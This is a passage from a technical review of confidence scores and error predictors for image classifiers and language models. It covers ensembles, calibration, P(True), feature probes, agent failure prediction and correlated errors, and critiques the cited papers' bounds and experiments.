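|---|---|---|---|
| Own confidence | 0.086 (0.142) | 0.033 (0.052) | 0.031 (0.066) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 (0.008) | 0.033 (0.045) | 0.032 (0.050) |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 0.081 (0.116) | 0.028 (0.034) | 0.028 (0.046) |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 (0.019) | 0.026 (0.026) | 0.026 (0.030) |

Temperature scaling hardly changed the excess AURC, while the ensembles reduced it by 24% for the small network, 21% for ResNet-18 and 16% for WideResNet-50. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the ensembles' improvement to better ranking.

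But an ensemble also gives different answers from a single network, and usually more accurate ones. Excess AURC falls when accuracy rises, even if the ranking is no better. If a score ranks answers at random, the excess is −a × ln(a), where a is the accuracy. This is 0.216 for a model that is 75% accurate and 0.179 for one that is 80% accurate, a 17% reduction even though both scores rank at random. The ensembles' advantage in the table therefore reflects both better answers and better ranking, in unknown proportions.

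The benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues suggests that most of the ensemble's lead over the single network comes from better answers. On datasets with three or more labels, the ensemble's relative error was about 8% lower than the single network's at both 99% coverage, where ranking hardly matters, and 70% coverage. If the ensemble had ranked its answers much better, its lead should have grown as coverage fell. On datasets with two labels, the ensemble and the single network had almost the same relative error at both coverages.

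One could isolate the ranking by using the ensemble only as an error predictor. A single network would give all the answers, and the ensemble's average probability for each answer would determine whether to accept it. The comparison would be unfair to a small error predictor, because the ensemble needs enough computing power to run five networks on every picture. An operator who can run the ensemble would also have little reason to use it this way, because its own answers are usually better than the single network's.

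Rabanser also developed a score that needs less compute because it doesn't require training several networks from scratch. It combines the predictions of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points during one training run. The score also uses how stable each prediction was during training, which the final network's output doesn't contain.

### A loss predictor on the classifier's features

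Rabanser and Papernot also trained loss predictors directly, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars (car photographs in 196 classes). They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on 80% of each training set and kept the other 20% for the predictor, a small network with two hidden layers. The predictor took as input the 512 numbers in the classifier's last layer before the output, and was trained with squared error to predict whether each of the classifier's answers was wrong. They repeated this after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and measured the predictor's advantage over the classifier's own confidence on the test set.

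On CIFAR-10, the advantage changed little during training for any of the four methods. On CIFAR-100, it rose substantially for own confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed almost constant for Self-Adaptive Training and the ensemble. On StanfordCars, it rose even more for own confidence and somewhat for Self-Adaptive Training, but showed no such rise for the ensemble.

These results fit the idea that error predictors have more to gain on harder problems. Harder problems also give the predictor more errors to learn from. The CIFAR training sets have 50,000 pictures each, of which the predictor had 10,000. A classifier that is 95% accurate makes 500 errors on those, and one that is 75% accurate makes 2,500. Gogulapati's 2026 error predictor for CIFAR-10 had only 76 errors to learn from, and it ranked answers worse than the classifier's own confidence did.

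The size of the gain is much less clear, because the published curves show only how much the advantage has changed since the first epoch. Suppose the predictor's advantage over one network is 0.05 both after the first epoch and at the end, while its advantage over another rises from 0.01 to 0.03. The first curve would end at zero and the second at 0.02, although the predictor has the larger final advantage over the first network. A flat curve for the ensemble could therefore mean that the predictor beat it by the same amount throughout.

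Part of the advantage may also come from rescaling the model's confidence. In the CIFAR-100 table, ResNet-18 had an expected calibration error of 0.052. This implies an average squared gap of at least 0.052², or about 0.0027, which a curve fitted to the model's confidence alone could remove without changing how the pictures rank. Temperature scaling only reduced the calibration error to 0.045, which still leaves an avoidable squared error of at least 0.0020. To show that the 512 features helped, the predictor would have to beat a flexible recalibration curve fitted to the same 20% of pictures.

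The comparison with the ensemble is also flawed because the ensemble's loss predictor received the average of the five networks' features. Networks with different random starting points end up with their features in different orders, so the seventeenth feature may respond to wheels in one network and headlights in another. Averaging them mixes unrelated quantities and discards much of what each network has learned. The predictor may have gained little on the ensemble because the ensemble's confidence was good, or because the averaged features were poor inputs. Giving it all 5 × 512 features without averaging would help separate the two explanations.

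The experiment also didn't test whether the held-out pictures would have been better used to train the classifier. An operator with 50,000 labelled pictures could train the classifier on all of them and use its own confidence to decide which pictures to reject, or train it on 40,000 and fit an error predictor to the other 10,000. The relevant comparison is between the selective risks of these two systems. The second starts with a less accurate classifier and has to make up the difference by choosing better which pictures to reject. Rabanser and Papernot measured the loss predictors' squared error, not selective risk, so we can't tell from their results which system an operator should prefer.

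### Errors in the theory

Rabanser and Papernot interpret their loss-predictor results through two bounds, and both have faults beyond the missing division by coverage. The first limits a system's shortfall from the perfect-ordering oracle to the sum of label noise, approximation error and ranking error. The approximation term is meant to measure how far the classifier is from the best possible one. For two labels, they define it as

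average of |q − P("malignant" given the input)| over the accepted inputs,

where q is the true probability that the model's answer is right. When the model answers "malignant", the two probabilities are the same by definition and the term is zero, however bad the answer is. When it answers "benign", q is one minus the other probability, and the term is usually positive even if "benign" is the best answer.

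Suppose half of all scans have a 90% chance of being malignant and the other half have a 10% chance. The best possible classifier answers "malignant" for the first half and "benign" for the second, and is right 90% of the time on each half. Its approximation error should be zero, but the formula gives 0 for the first half and |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8 for the second, an average of 0.4 when every answer is accepted.

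The bound fails when the model makes the opposite mistake. Suppose every scan has a 10% chance of being malignant and the model always answers "malignant". The approximation term is zero, the label noise is 0.1, and the ranking error is zero because all the answers are equally likely to be right, so the bound limits the shortfall to 0.1. At 10% coverage, however, the oracle accepts only right answers while the real system is right 10% of the time, so the shortfall is 0.9.

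One repair is to define the term as the probability that the best answer is right minus the probability that the model's answer is right. The term is then 0 in the first example and 0.8 in the second, where the sum becomes 0.9 and equals the shortfall. But this makes the bound hold even without the ranking term, because the first two terms add up to the selective risk, and a system can't fall short of the oracle by more than its selective risk. In the four-group example at 50% coverage, with two labels, the repaired terms are 0.125 for noise, 0 for approximation and 0.075 for ranking. They add up to 0.200, while the shortfall is 0.125. The sum counts the ranking error twice, so it can't be used to divide the shortfall among its causes.

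The second bound connects the loss predictor's advantage to ranking error, and its proof contains a mistake. If "malignant" is coded as 1 and "benign" as 0, the residual (the true label minus the model's answer) is −1 when the model wrongly answers "malignant" and +1 when it wrongly answers "benign". Its square is 1 in both cases, so the squared residual counts errors. The proof replaces the squared residual with the residual, so the two kinds of error cancel out instead of adding up.

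In the four-group example, suppose each group contains both answers in equal numbers, with the same error rate for each answer. The residuals then average zero in group B and in group C. At 50% coverage, the proof's formula would give a ranking error of zero, even though selecting by the model's own confidence wrongly accepts half of C instead of half of B and lowers accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

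Rabanser and Papernot claim that the size of the advantage precisely measures the remaining ranking error, but neither their proof nor their curves support this. Their measurements of excess AURC don't depend on either bound. They could measure the ranking gain directly by ranking the same network's test answers once by its own confidence and once by the loss predictor, then comparing the selective risk at each coverage.

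## Why do language models leave more room for an error predictor?

An image classifier's confidence, even when poor, is an estimate of the probability that a label is correct. A language model's posterior instead estimates how a text will continue, which is only loosely related to whether the text is true. The model outputs a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of text.

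### Token probabilities and right answers

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose someone asks a perfect model of text for the capital of Australia, and it gives a total probability of 0.90 to responses that name Canberra and 0.10 to responses that name Sydney. If the Canberra answer has ten equally likely phrasings and the Sydney answer has only one, each Canberra response has a probability of 0.09 and the Sydney response has 0.10. The most probable response is therefore wrong, even though the model gives the right answer a total probability of 0.90.

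The probability of an answer is a sum over its phrasings:

P(answer | question) = sum of P(response | question) over all responses that give that answer.

Nobody can list every phrasing of an answer, but an operator can sample 20 responses and count how many name Canberra. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of many phrasings if the model answers with a single letter, because its probabilities for the letters are then a posterior much like an image classifier's.

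Even the summed probability can be far from the posterior probability that an answer is correct. If 30% of the texts that answer a question repeat a popular misconception, a perfect model of text gives that misconception a probability of 0.30, although its probability of being correct is 0. More pretraining on the same kind of text wouldn't fix this.

A response's probability also depends on its length. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a response of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.67 and one of 200 tokens has 0.02. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but the average still depends on the kind of text in the response. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured token certainty in five reasoning models. In every model, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher certainty on average than word-like tokens, and the later pieces of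 a split word had higher certainty than the first piece. A response with more formulas can therefore score higher whether or not it is right. Leaving out the later pieces of words didn't reliably improve the ranking.

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give responses that people or automatic graders prefer. This *post-training* changes what the probabilities mean. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and nothing in the question shows which. A pretrained model that gives A a probability of 0.70 is calibrated. But if training rewards only right answers, the model gets the highest average reward by always answering A. Training therefore pushes its probability for A towards 1, even though A is still right only 70% of the time.

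Many training methods add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The best probabilities are then proportional to

pretrained probability × exp(expected reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and β = 0.2, the probability of A rises from 0.70 to 0.945. In this simple case the new confidence still rises with the old one, so a recalibration curve could undo the change, and an error predictor would have no ranking to improve. Real rewards may also favour a certain tone or length, which can raise a response's probability by an amount that has nothing to do with whether it is right. No single curve can undo that. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) contains an early example of the damage: the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, and post-training made its calibration clearly worse.

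### Asking the model, or training a predictor

An operator can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is right, and read off the probability of "yes". This score, called P(True), comes from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that language models can accurately judge their own answers to multiple-choice questions. P(True) makes the base model a two-label classifier of its own answers, so an error predictor with a lower squared error would again show where the model's probabilities are wrong.

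In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) compared P(True) with trained error predictors. They collected free-form responses to MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and had a judge model mark each response against the right answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to predict the marks from the question and the response. A predictor for a single base model learned from nearly 10,000 marked responses. A general predictor learned from eight such sets, each from a different base model, and also received the base model's name.

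The table gives the AUROC on new questions, with the expected calibration error in brackets. Of the three models, only Llama3-70B was one of the general predictor's eight base models.

| Base model | Its own P(True) | Predictor trained on this model | General predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 (0.200) | not listed | 0.849 (0.025) |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 (0.042) | 0.853 (0.026) | 0.876 (0.017) |
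| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 (0.074) | 0.876 (0.022) | 0.877 (0.029) |

The general predictor raised the AUROC by 0.27 for Llama3-70B and 0.23 for Phi-3-mini, but by less than 0.02 for Qwen3-32B. All three base models had been through post-training, so the Qwen3-32B result suggests that a model's own confidence can still rank answers well after post-training. Most of the gain for Qwen3-32B was in calibration, and a curve fitted to P(True) might have achieved that too.

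For Llama3-70B, the general predictor allowed 30% more coverage than P(True) at a selective risk of 5%, partly because P(True) was such a weak baseline. P(True) predicted whether answers were marked correct with 79.8% accuracy and had a calibration error of 0.200. A model that is right about 80% of the time and assigns near-certain probability to "yes" for every answer would have almost exactly these figures. A differently worded question, or a count of how often sampled responses agree, might have narrowed the difference.

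These predictors also had two advantages over the image predictors. A base model that answers 78% of questions correctly makes about 2,200 errors in 10,000 answers, far more than Gogulapati's predictor had to learn from. Qwen3-8B also starts with extensive knowledge of the exam subjects, so it can evaluate both the answer itself and the base model's tendencies.

Xiao and colleagues estimated how much this knowledge contributes by hiding parts of the input. Adding the base model's chosen letter to the question raised the general predictor's accuracy by 7 percentage points and the single-model predictor's by 4. Adding the full response raised accuracy further, because its phrasing is also informative. But when the general predictor was given only the question and the letter, hiding the base model's name lowered its AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Much of its success therefore comes from checking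 the answer, and little from information about which model gave it.

The predictor's ranking of answers also carried over to a different set of questions, but its probabilities needed recalibrating. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the general predictor trained on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.896, about the same as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself. Its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA, but recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031. An operator with few marked answers could therefore use a predictor trained on other questions and recalibrate it with those answers.

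An error predictor can work before the base model answers. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) asked models whether idioms, metaphors and similar expressions were literal or figurative. They then fitted small classifiers to predict the models' mistakes from the probabilities that the models gave to the tokens of the question. Their main measure was surprisal, −log₂ P(token), so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

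These classifiers detected errors better than simpler summaries of the same probabilities, especially for small models. On the hardest datasets, the simpler summaries had an F1 score of zero for several larger models, which means they caught no errors at their thresholds, though their scores could still have ranked the inputs better than chance. All the baselines also used only the question, so the study doesn't show whether surprisal adds information beyond the model's confidence in its answer.

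### Does a model know its own errors better than another model does?

A base model might have *privileged knowledge*, meaning information about its own correctness that another model can't get from the question. If so, an error predictor should use the base model's internal features, or the base model should serve as the predictor.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own errors and each other's. When given the responses, Qwen2.5-72B predicted both models' errors better, probably because it can answer more of the questions correctly. When given only the questions, the two did about equally well on either model's errors. Llama3-70B predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted it with 78.2%. But Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting that it is right would do just as well. These accuracies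 are therefore weak evidence for or against a model having privileged knowledge of its own correctness.

Ashuach and colleagues ran a more sensitive test on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal features, to predict whether a given base model would answer a question correctly. The probes read the features at the end of the question, before any answer. Some read the base model's own features and others read those of a different model. On three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics, reading the base model's own features generally gave no advantage. The exception was Gemma-2-9B on factual questions, and its features were also unusually good at predicting the other models' errors.

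The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that reads another model's features can therefore succeed by predicting whether that model is right. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. A small advantage for the base model's own features then appeared on factual questions, but not on mathematical ones. This would make sense if factual errors depend on what a particular model has memorised, while different models find the same mathematical problems hard.

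The advantage of about 5% that Ashuach and colleagues report is easy to overstate, because it is the share of the gap between the best alternative's AUROC and a perfect AUROC that the base model's features closed. When they added a fourth, larger model, the largest gain in AUROC averaged over layers was 0.034, for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA. They report that this closed 6.8% of the gap, which implies an AUROC of about 0.53 for the base model's features and 0.50 for the best alternative. The gain at the best single layer was 0.081.

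Testing on disagreements, where only one of the two models is right, also puts the other model's features at a disadvantage. Any sign in them that the other model will succeed is then a sign that the base model has failed, whereas on ordinary questions the same sign helps predict whether the base model is right. An operator can't pick out the disagreements before knowing the answers, so the results on all the questions matter more in practice. Those results favour whichever model has the better features.

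This also explains an earlier finding about closed models, whose suppliers may not reveal token probabilities. According to Xiao and colleagues, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence of open Llama models could predict the errors of GPT models better than the confidence the GPT models stated in words. A substitute can work without access to the closed model because many of the same questions are hard for different models. It will be less useful where the models also make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

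A probe that reads the base model's features may also learn the model's judgement of its answer rather than whether the answer is right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled several answers to each question from four models and later asked the same models whether those answers were right. Where a model confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one, probes fitted to tell right answers from wrong ones often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. These cases are a selected minority, and such a probe can still have a good overall AUROC because the model's judgement is usually correct. But the probe would add little to P(True), which already measures that judgement.

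### A hard question or a bad attempt?

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. An error predictor can therefore succeed by recognising hard questions or by recognising which attempts have gone wrong.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, illustrate the difference with a model that succeeds on 90% of attempts at easy tasks and 10% of attempts at hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A score that knows only whether a task is hard has an AUROC of 0.90 over all attempts. Among attempts at the same task its AUROC is 0.50, because they all have the same score. In general,

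pooled AUROC = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC across tasks,

where w is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same task. With many tasks, w is tiny. With one attempt per task it is zero, so the pooled figure contains no comparison between attempts at the same task.

Shi and Assunção then studied real coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run tests over many steps. Seven models each attempted 500 software problems once. The error predictors read the text of the first 10, 20 or 40 steps and forecast whether the attempt would fail. Among attempts still running at step 20, there were 494,109 pairs of a failed and a successful attempt, but only about 1,700 of these pairs (0.34%) came from the same problem. A predictor that ranked those 1,700 pairs correctly and guessed on the rest would have had a pooled AUROC of about 0.502.

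The predictors reached a pooled AUROC of 0.62 to 0.63. A difficulty score was calculated as the share of 16 other models that had failed the problem. It reached 0.924 without using the attempt. Combining it with the identity of the model gave 0.929, and also adding the better text predictor's score changed the result by −0.001 (90% interval −0.003 to 0). In all 18 versions that Shi and Assunção tried, this change was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.02 that they had set in advance.

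On pairs of attempts at the same problem, the predictors had an AUROC of about 0.61, but this is weak evidence that they had learned something about the attempts themselves. Each model had tried each problem only once, so these pairs compared different models, and knowing only which model made each attempt gave an AUROC of 0.724. When the generally weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed, the predictors scored about 0.42, worse than chance. They had apparently recognised the weaker model from its text and predicted failure regardless of how the attempt was going.

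This is a serious warning about pooled results, but it doesn't prove that errors are unpredictable. The difficulty score comes from 16 other models' attempts at the same problem. An operator with a new problem has no such record, so a predictor that estimates difficulty from the text could still be useful. The predictors were also fairly simple. Most used word statistics, and the largest was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. None used the agents' internal features or token probabilities, so the study doesn't compare an error predictor with a model's own confidence.

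Separating bad attempts from hard tasks requires repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) used 80,036 attempts by three Llama models at 3,591 coding tasks to compare a predictor that reads the attempt so far with a score based only on how often the model fails the task.

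| Score | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within the same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Predictor after 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Predictor after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Predictor after 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Predictor after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The predictor learned something about the attempt itself, but mostly late in the attempt, and fewer than half of the attempts lasted 20 turns. In a second collection of 67,074 attempts by a stronger coding model, the AUROC within tasks stayed near chance throughout, between 0.49 and 0.51. Probes on a model's internal features were also weak early on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that stopping bad attempts early would be worthwhile only if the AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

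The same weakness affects predictors that read a model's written reasoning. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a published probe that forecasts success from the model's internal signals. After only four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. On 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, a difficulty estimate that did not use the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.873. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also found a sharp drop in performance when comparing only attempts at the same question.

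The base model's own confidence has the same weakness, so these results don't favour it over a separate predictor. Across all five models and four certainty measures they tested, Zhou and colleagues found that token certainty was better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right answers from wrong ones to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was close to chance at separating right and wrong answers to the same question.

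Whether this matters depends on what the operator plans to do. An operator deciding which questions to pass to a person needs the probability that the model's answer is right, which depends largely on difficulty. But difficulty can be misleading when the operator is deciding whether to retry. In Shi and Assunção's example, 1,000 attempts would include 450 failures on hard tasks and 50 on easy ones. Retrying the 450 would fix 45 of them, and retrying the 50 would also fix 45. A predictor that flags only hard tasks therefore selects the failures that a second attempt is least likely to fix.

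Zhou and colleagues found that certainty early in a response mostly reflects the difficulty of the question, while the weaker signal about the particular answer is concentrated near the end. They therefore used early certainty to decide how many responses to generate, and late certainty to weight the votes when the responses disagreed. This method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a plain majority vote over 256 responses, and generated 82.4% fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens came from identifying which questions were hard. Weighting the votes improved average accuracy, but the gain varied from model to model.

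## Does an error predictor that reads the model's features miss the same errors?

ConfidNet, Rabanser and Papernot's loss predictors and the probes on language models all read features that the base model computed. They miss some of the same errors but not necessarily all, depending on whether the relevant information is missing from the features or only unused. If the base model gets a picture wrong because its features leave out the one detail that matters, a predictor that reads the same features doesn't have that detail either. But if the features contain the detail and the base model didn't use it, the predictor may catch the error.

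### Lost and unused information

Let s again be the model's own confidence at an input and q the true probability that its answer is right. Let r be the average of q over all inputs with the same feature vector. A predictor that reads only the features has to give all these inputs the same score, and r is the score with the lowest squared error. The output layer computes own confidence from the same features, so s is also constant among these inputs, and the avoidable squared error splits in two:

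average of (s − q)² = average of (s − r)² + average of (r − q)².

The first part comes from information that the features contain but the model's own confidence doesn't use. An error predictor that reads the features can remove this part, given enough data. The second part comes from information that the network lost while computing its features, and no predictor that reads only those features can recover that information.

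In the four-group example, the two parts add up to 0.01125. If the network gives groups B and C different feature vectors, r equals q in every group and the predictor can gain all 0.01125. If it gives both groups the same vector, r is 0.80 for both and the predictor gains nothing, no matter how many labelled errors it has.

An error predictor that reads the model's features can be calibrated and still miss every error. Suppose 1,000 photographs of wolves and 20 of huskies in snow produce the same features, and the base model answers "wolf" each time. The best predictor gives each answer a 98% chance of being right. This matches the actual share of right answers, but an operator who trusts it will accept the wrong answer for all 20 huskies.

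Real networks rarely give two different pictures exactly the same features, so strictly speaking they lose very little information. But the difference between two groups may still be too small to use. Suppose B and C differ in only one feature, whose values form two bell curves of equal width with centres a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Nearly every value is then about as common in B as in C, and even the best predictor can remove only about 1% of the 0.01125. Small differences across hundreds of features could add up to more, but they would be hard to learn from a few hundred labelled errors.

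As Gollakota and colleagues point out, reading the model's features mainly helps a predictor that is too small to recompute them from the input. In practice, the benefit to such a predictor depends on how much useful information the network has computed that is not reflected in its confidence.

### What own confidence leaves out

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) looked for this unused information in image classifiers. Their main example is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that describes each picture with 768 features. The model's own confidence reduces these to one number. For any given picture, confidence changes fastest along one direction in the feature space, and a tiny step in any of the 767 directions at right angles to that one barely changes it. Shin and Kim call this a structural blind spot.

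The count is less damning than it seems, because any smooth score that turns 768 features into one number has 767 such directions, even the true probability of being right. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their argument is local and shows only where additional information would have to lie, so it takes an experiment to find out whether there is any.

An experiment also has to combine the new score with the model's own confidence, because a score can predict errors well by itself and still add nothing to that confidence. In the four-group example, we can compare a copy of the model's own confidence with a score that only separates B from C (1 for B, 0 for C, and 0.5 for A and D).

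| Score | AUROC alone | AUROC combined with own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of own confidence | 0.696 | 0.696 |
| Score that only separates B from C | 0.668 | 0.752 |

The second score is worse alone, but combining it with own confidence gives the best ranking possible.

Shin and Kim found the same pattern in trained networks. They measured how far a picture's features lie from those of training pictures, and varied the distance formula, the feature directions it covers and the pictures used for comparison. Comparing a picture with training pictures in its predicted class, instead of the whole training set, raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with the network's own confidence, this advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. They conclude that such distances mostly measure how well the network separates the classes, which its confidence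 already reflects.

Their method, CANARY, finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training pictures vary most, and removes those directions from the features. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions. CANARY then compares a new picture's remaining features with those of correctly classified training pictures in the predicted class, and records the distance to the hundredth nearest. A large distance means that the picture is unusual for that class in ways that the main directions don't describe.

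To put the two signals on a common scale, CANARY compares each with correctly classified validation pictures. Let t be the share of those pictures with a larger distance, and m the share with lower confidence. The combined score is

w × ln(m) + (1 − w) × ln(t),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose one picture has m = 0.60 and t = 0.02, so the network is fairly confident but the picture is very unusual for its class. Another has m = 0.40 and t = 0.50. With w = 0.80 the scores are −1.19 and −0.87, and an operator would accept the second picture first. With w = 0.95 they are −0.68 and −0.91, which restores the order given by confidence.

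CANARY needs labelled errors only to choose w, so it largely avoids the shortage of errors that limits other predictors. But for the same reason, it learns very little about which kinds of picture the network gets wrong. It also gives a ranking rather than a probability, so an operator who needs to weigh the consequences of decisions would still have to calibrate it.

### How much CANARY gains

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks on 77 test sets each, without refitting anything to the new images. The sets covered 15 kinds of corruption at 5 levels of severity, ImageNet-A (natural photographs that are unusually hard to classify) and ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions). CANARY matched or beat the network's own confidence in 382 of the 385 comparisons by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest AUROC loss was 0.0002.

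The table gives averages over the 77 test sets for three of the networks.

| Network | AUROC of own confidence on ordinary pictures | Weight w | Own confidence on changed pictures | CANARY on changed pictures | Reduction in excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 7.3% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 10.9% |

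These gains are consistent but small, at less than one point of AUROC even for EfficientNet-B4. The 385 comparisons are also far from independent, since 375 of them use corrupted copies of the same ImageNet validation photographs. CANARY gives the model's own confidence 95% of the weight, so it will rarely do much worse than that confidence alone. Its almost complete lack of losses therefore mostly reflects this weighting rather than how much it detects.

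The gains are larger when the model's own confidence is worse at ranking ordinary pictures, a pattern Shin and Kim call the headroom law. They checked it on two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their final stage of training. The version whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.08 points on changed pictures, and the one at 0.865 gained 0.42. Shin and Kim say this isolates the quality of the confidence as the cause, but different training also changes the features, and the comparison covers only one pair of networks.

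The pattern is useful because an operator can test how well a model's own confidence works on ordinary pictures before deciding whether to add an error predictor. But it also suggests that some of the largest gains may have been available without reading the features. EfficientNet-B4 has the worst confidence of all the networks, even though it is more accurate than some of them. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* repaired this kind of network with a simple change to the raw outputs, and Shin and Kim didn't include that repair among the 19 scores they used for comparison.

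Shin and Kim's results also weaken part of their explanation, the claim that a feature-based score escapes duplication only by removing the main directions. When they varied the share of directions removed from none to 90%, CANARY's AUROC changed by at most 0.0021, and by less than 0.001 for Swin-B, a network on which CANARY gains a lot. A distance in the full feature space therefore works about as well once they combine it with the model's own confidence. The comparison with the predicted class seems to matter more. SIRC, an earlier score that combines confidence with the overall size of a leftover component, regardless of the predicted class, fell below the model's own confidence by up to 0.039 AUROC.

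Even so, a predictor that reads a frozen network's features doesn't necessarily inherit all of the network's errors. CANARY is computed from such features, and it ranks the answers of all five networks better than their own confidence does. Larger gains than CANARY's are also possible. On ImageNet-R, a score called fDBD, which measures how close a picture's features are to the boundaries between labels, had an AUROC of 0.856 for ViT-B/16, against 0.827 for the model's own confidence and 0.829 for CANARY. But fDBD did much worse than the model's own confidence on noisy photographs (0.814 against 0.858), and an operator usually can't know in advance which kind of change to expect.

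Shin and Kim concede one kind of shared error. If a picture's features are typical of the wrong class, its distance is small and the model's confidence is high, so CANARY accepts it. The 20 huskies are an example, and catching them requires information from another source.

### Borrowing another model's features

An external source can help even if it is bad at the base model's task. A light sensor can't recognise animals, but if group B were photographs taken by day and group C photographs taken by night, the sensor's reading would recover the whole 0.01125, even if the network gave both groups the same features. A second model can help in the same way if it keeps a detail that the first one lost.

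The clearest test of this is *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which studied errors that language models repeat. A model's wrong default answer counted as a self-consistent error if 15 more sampled answers to the same question all meant the same thing. As models in the Qwen and Llama families got larger, their other errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

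The table shows how well several scores separate Llama3.1-8B's right answers from each kind of error on science questions, measured by AUROC. The last row adds a probe that reads the features of Qwen2.5-14B after that model has processed the question and Llama's answer.

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of meanings among sampled answers | 0.461 | 0.882 |
| P(True) | 0.625 | 0.763 |
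| Probe on the model's own features | 0.792 | 0.925 |
| Own features and a second model's features | 0.866 | 0.941 |

The first score was bound to fail because Tan and colleagues selected errors for which the samples don't vary. The probe on the model's own features detects these errors much better than the model does when asked whether its answer is right, so the features contain evidence that isn't reflected in the model's stated judgement. But the probe detects these errors less well than other errors, and using the second model's features closes more than half of that gap.

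Across four base models and two sets of questions, adding the second model always helped, by between 1.5 and 8 points of AUROC when the probes had trained on the same set of questions. A second model can help because it is different or because it is better, and Tan and colleagues' comparison of verifiers gives some evidence for both. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on its own features had an AUROC of 0.825. Two smaller models, one from the Qwen series and one from the Llama series, each scored about 0.813 alone. Adding the small Qwen model raised the AUROC to 0.836, and adding the small Llama model raised it to 0.845. Two models of about 70 billion parameters reached 0.869 and 0.874 alone, and for the larger Qwen model the best combination did not use the base model's features. So most of the benefit of a large verifier comes from its being better. Difference seems to help as well, but the gap between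 the two small models' gains is only about 0.01, on one set of questions, and could be chance.

Tan and colleagues chose this method after noticing that self-consistent errors rarely overlap across models. Llama3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The figure is low partly because Llama is five times as large, and partly because the figure excludes questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer most of the time but not always.

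### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Larger surveys are less encouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. For 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard with four-option exam questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard with more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

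This is compatible with the 9.6%, which is a share of all of one model's consistent errors, including those on questions the other model answers correctly. For example, a second model might be wrong on a fifth of the questions the first gets wrong, and give the same wrong answer on half of those. It would then repeat 10% of the first model's errors, even though the two agree 50% of the time when both are wrong.

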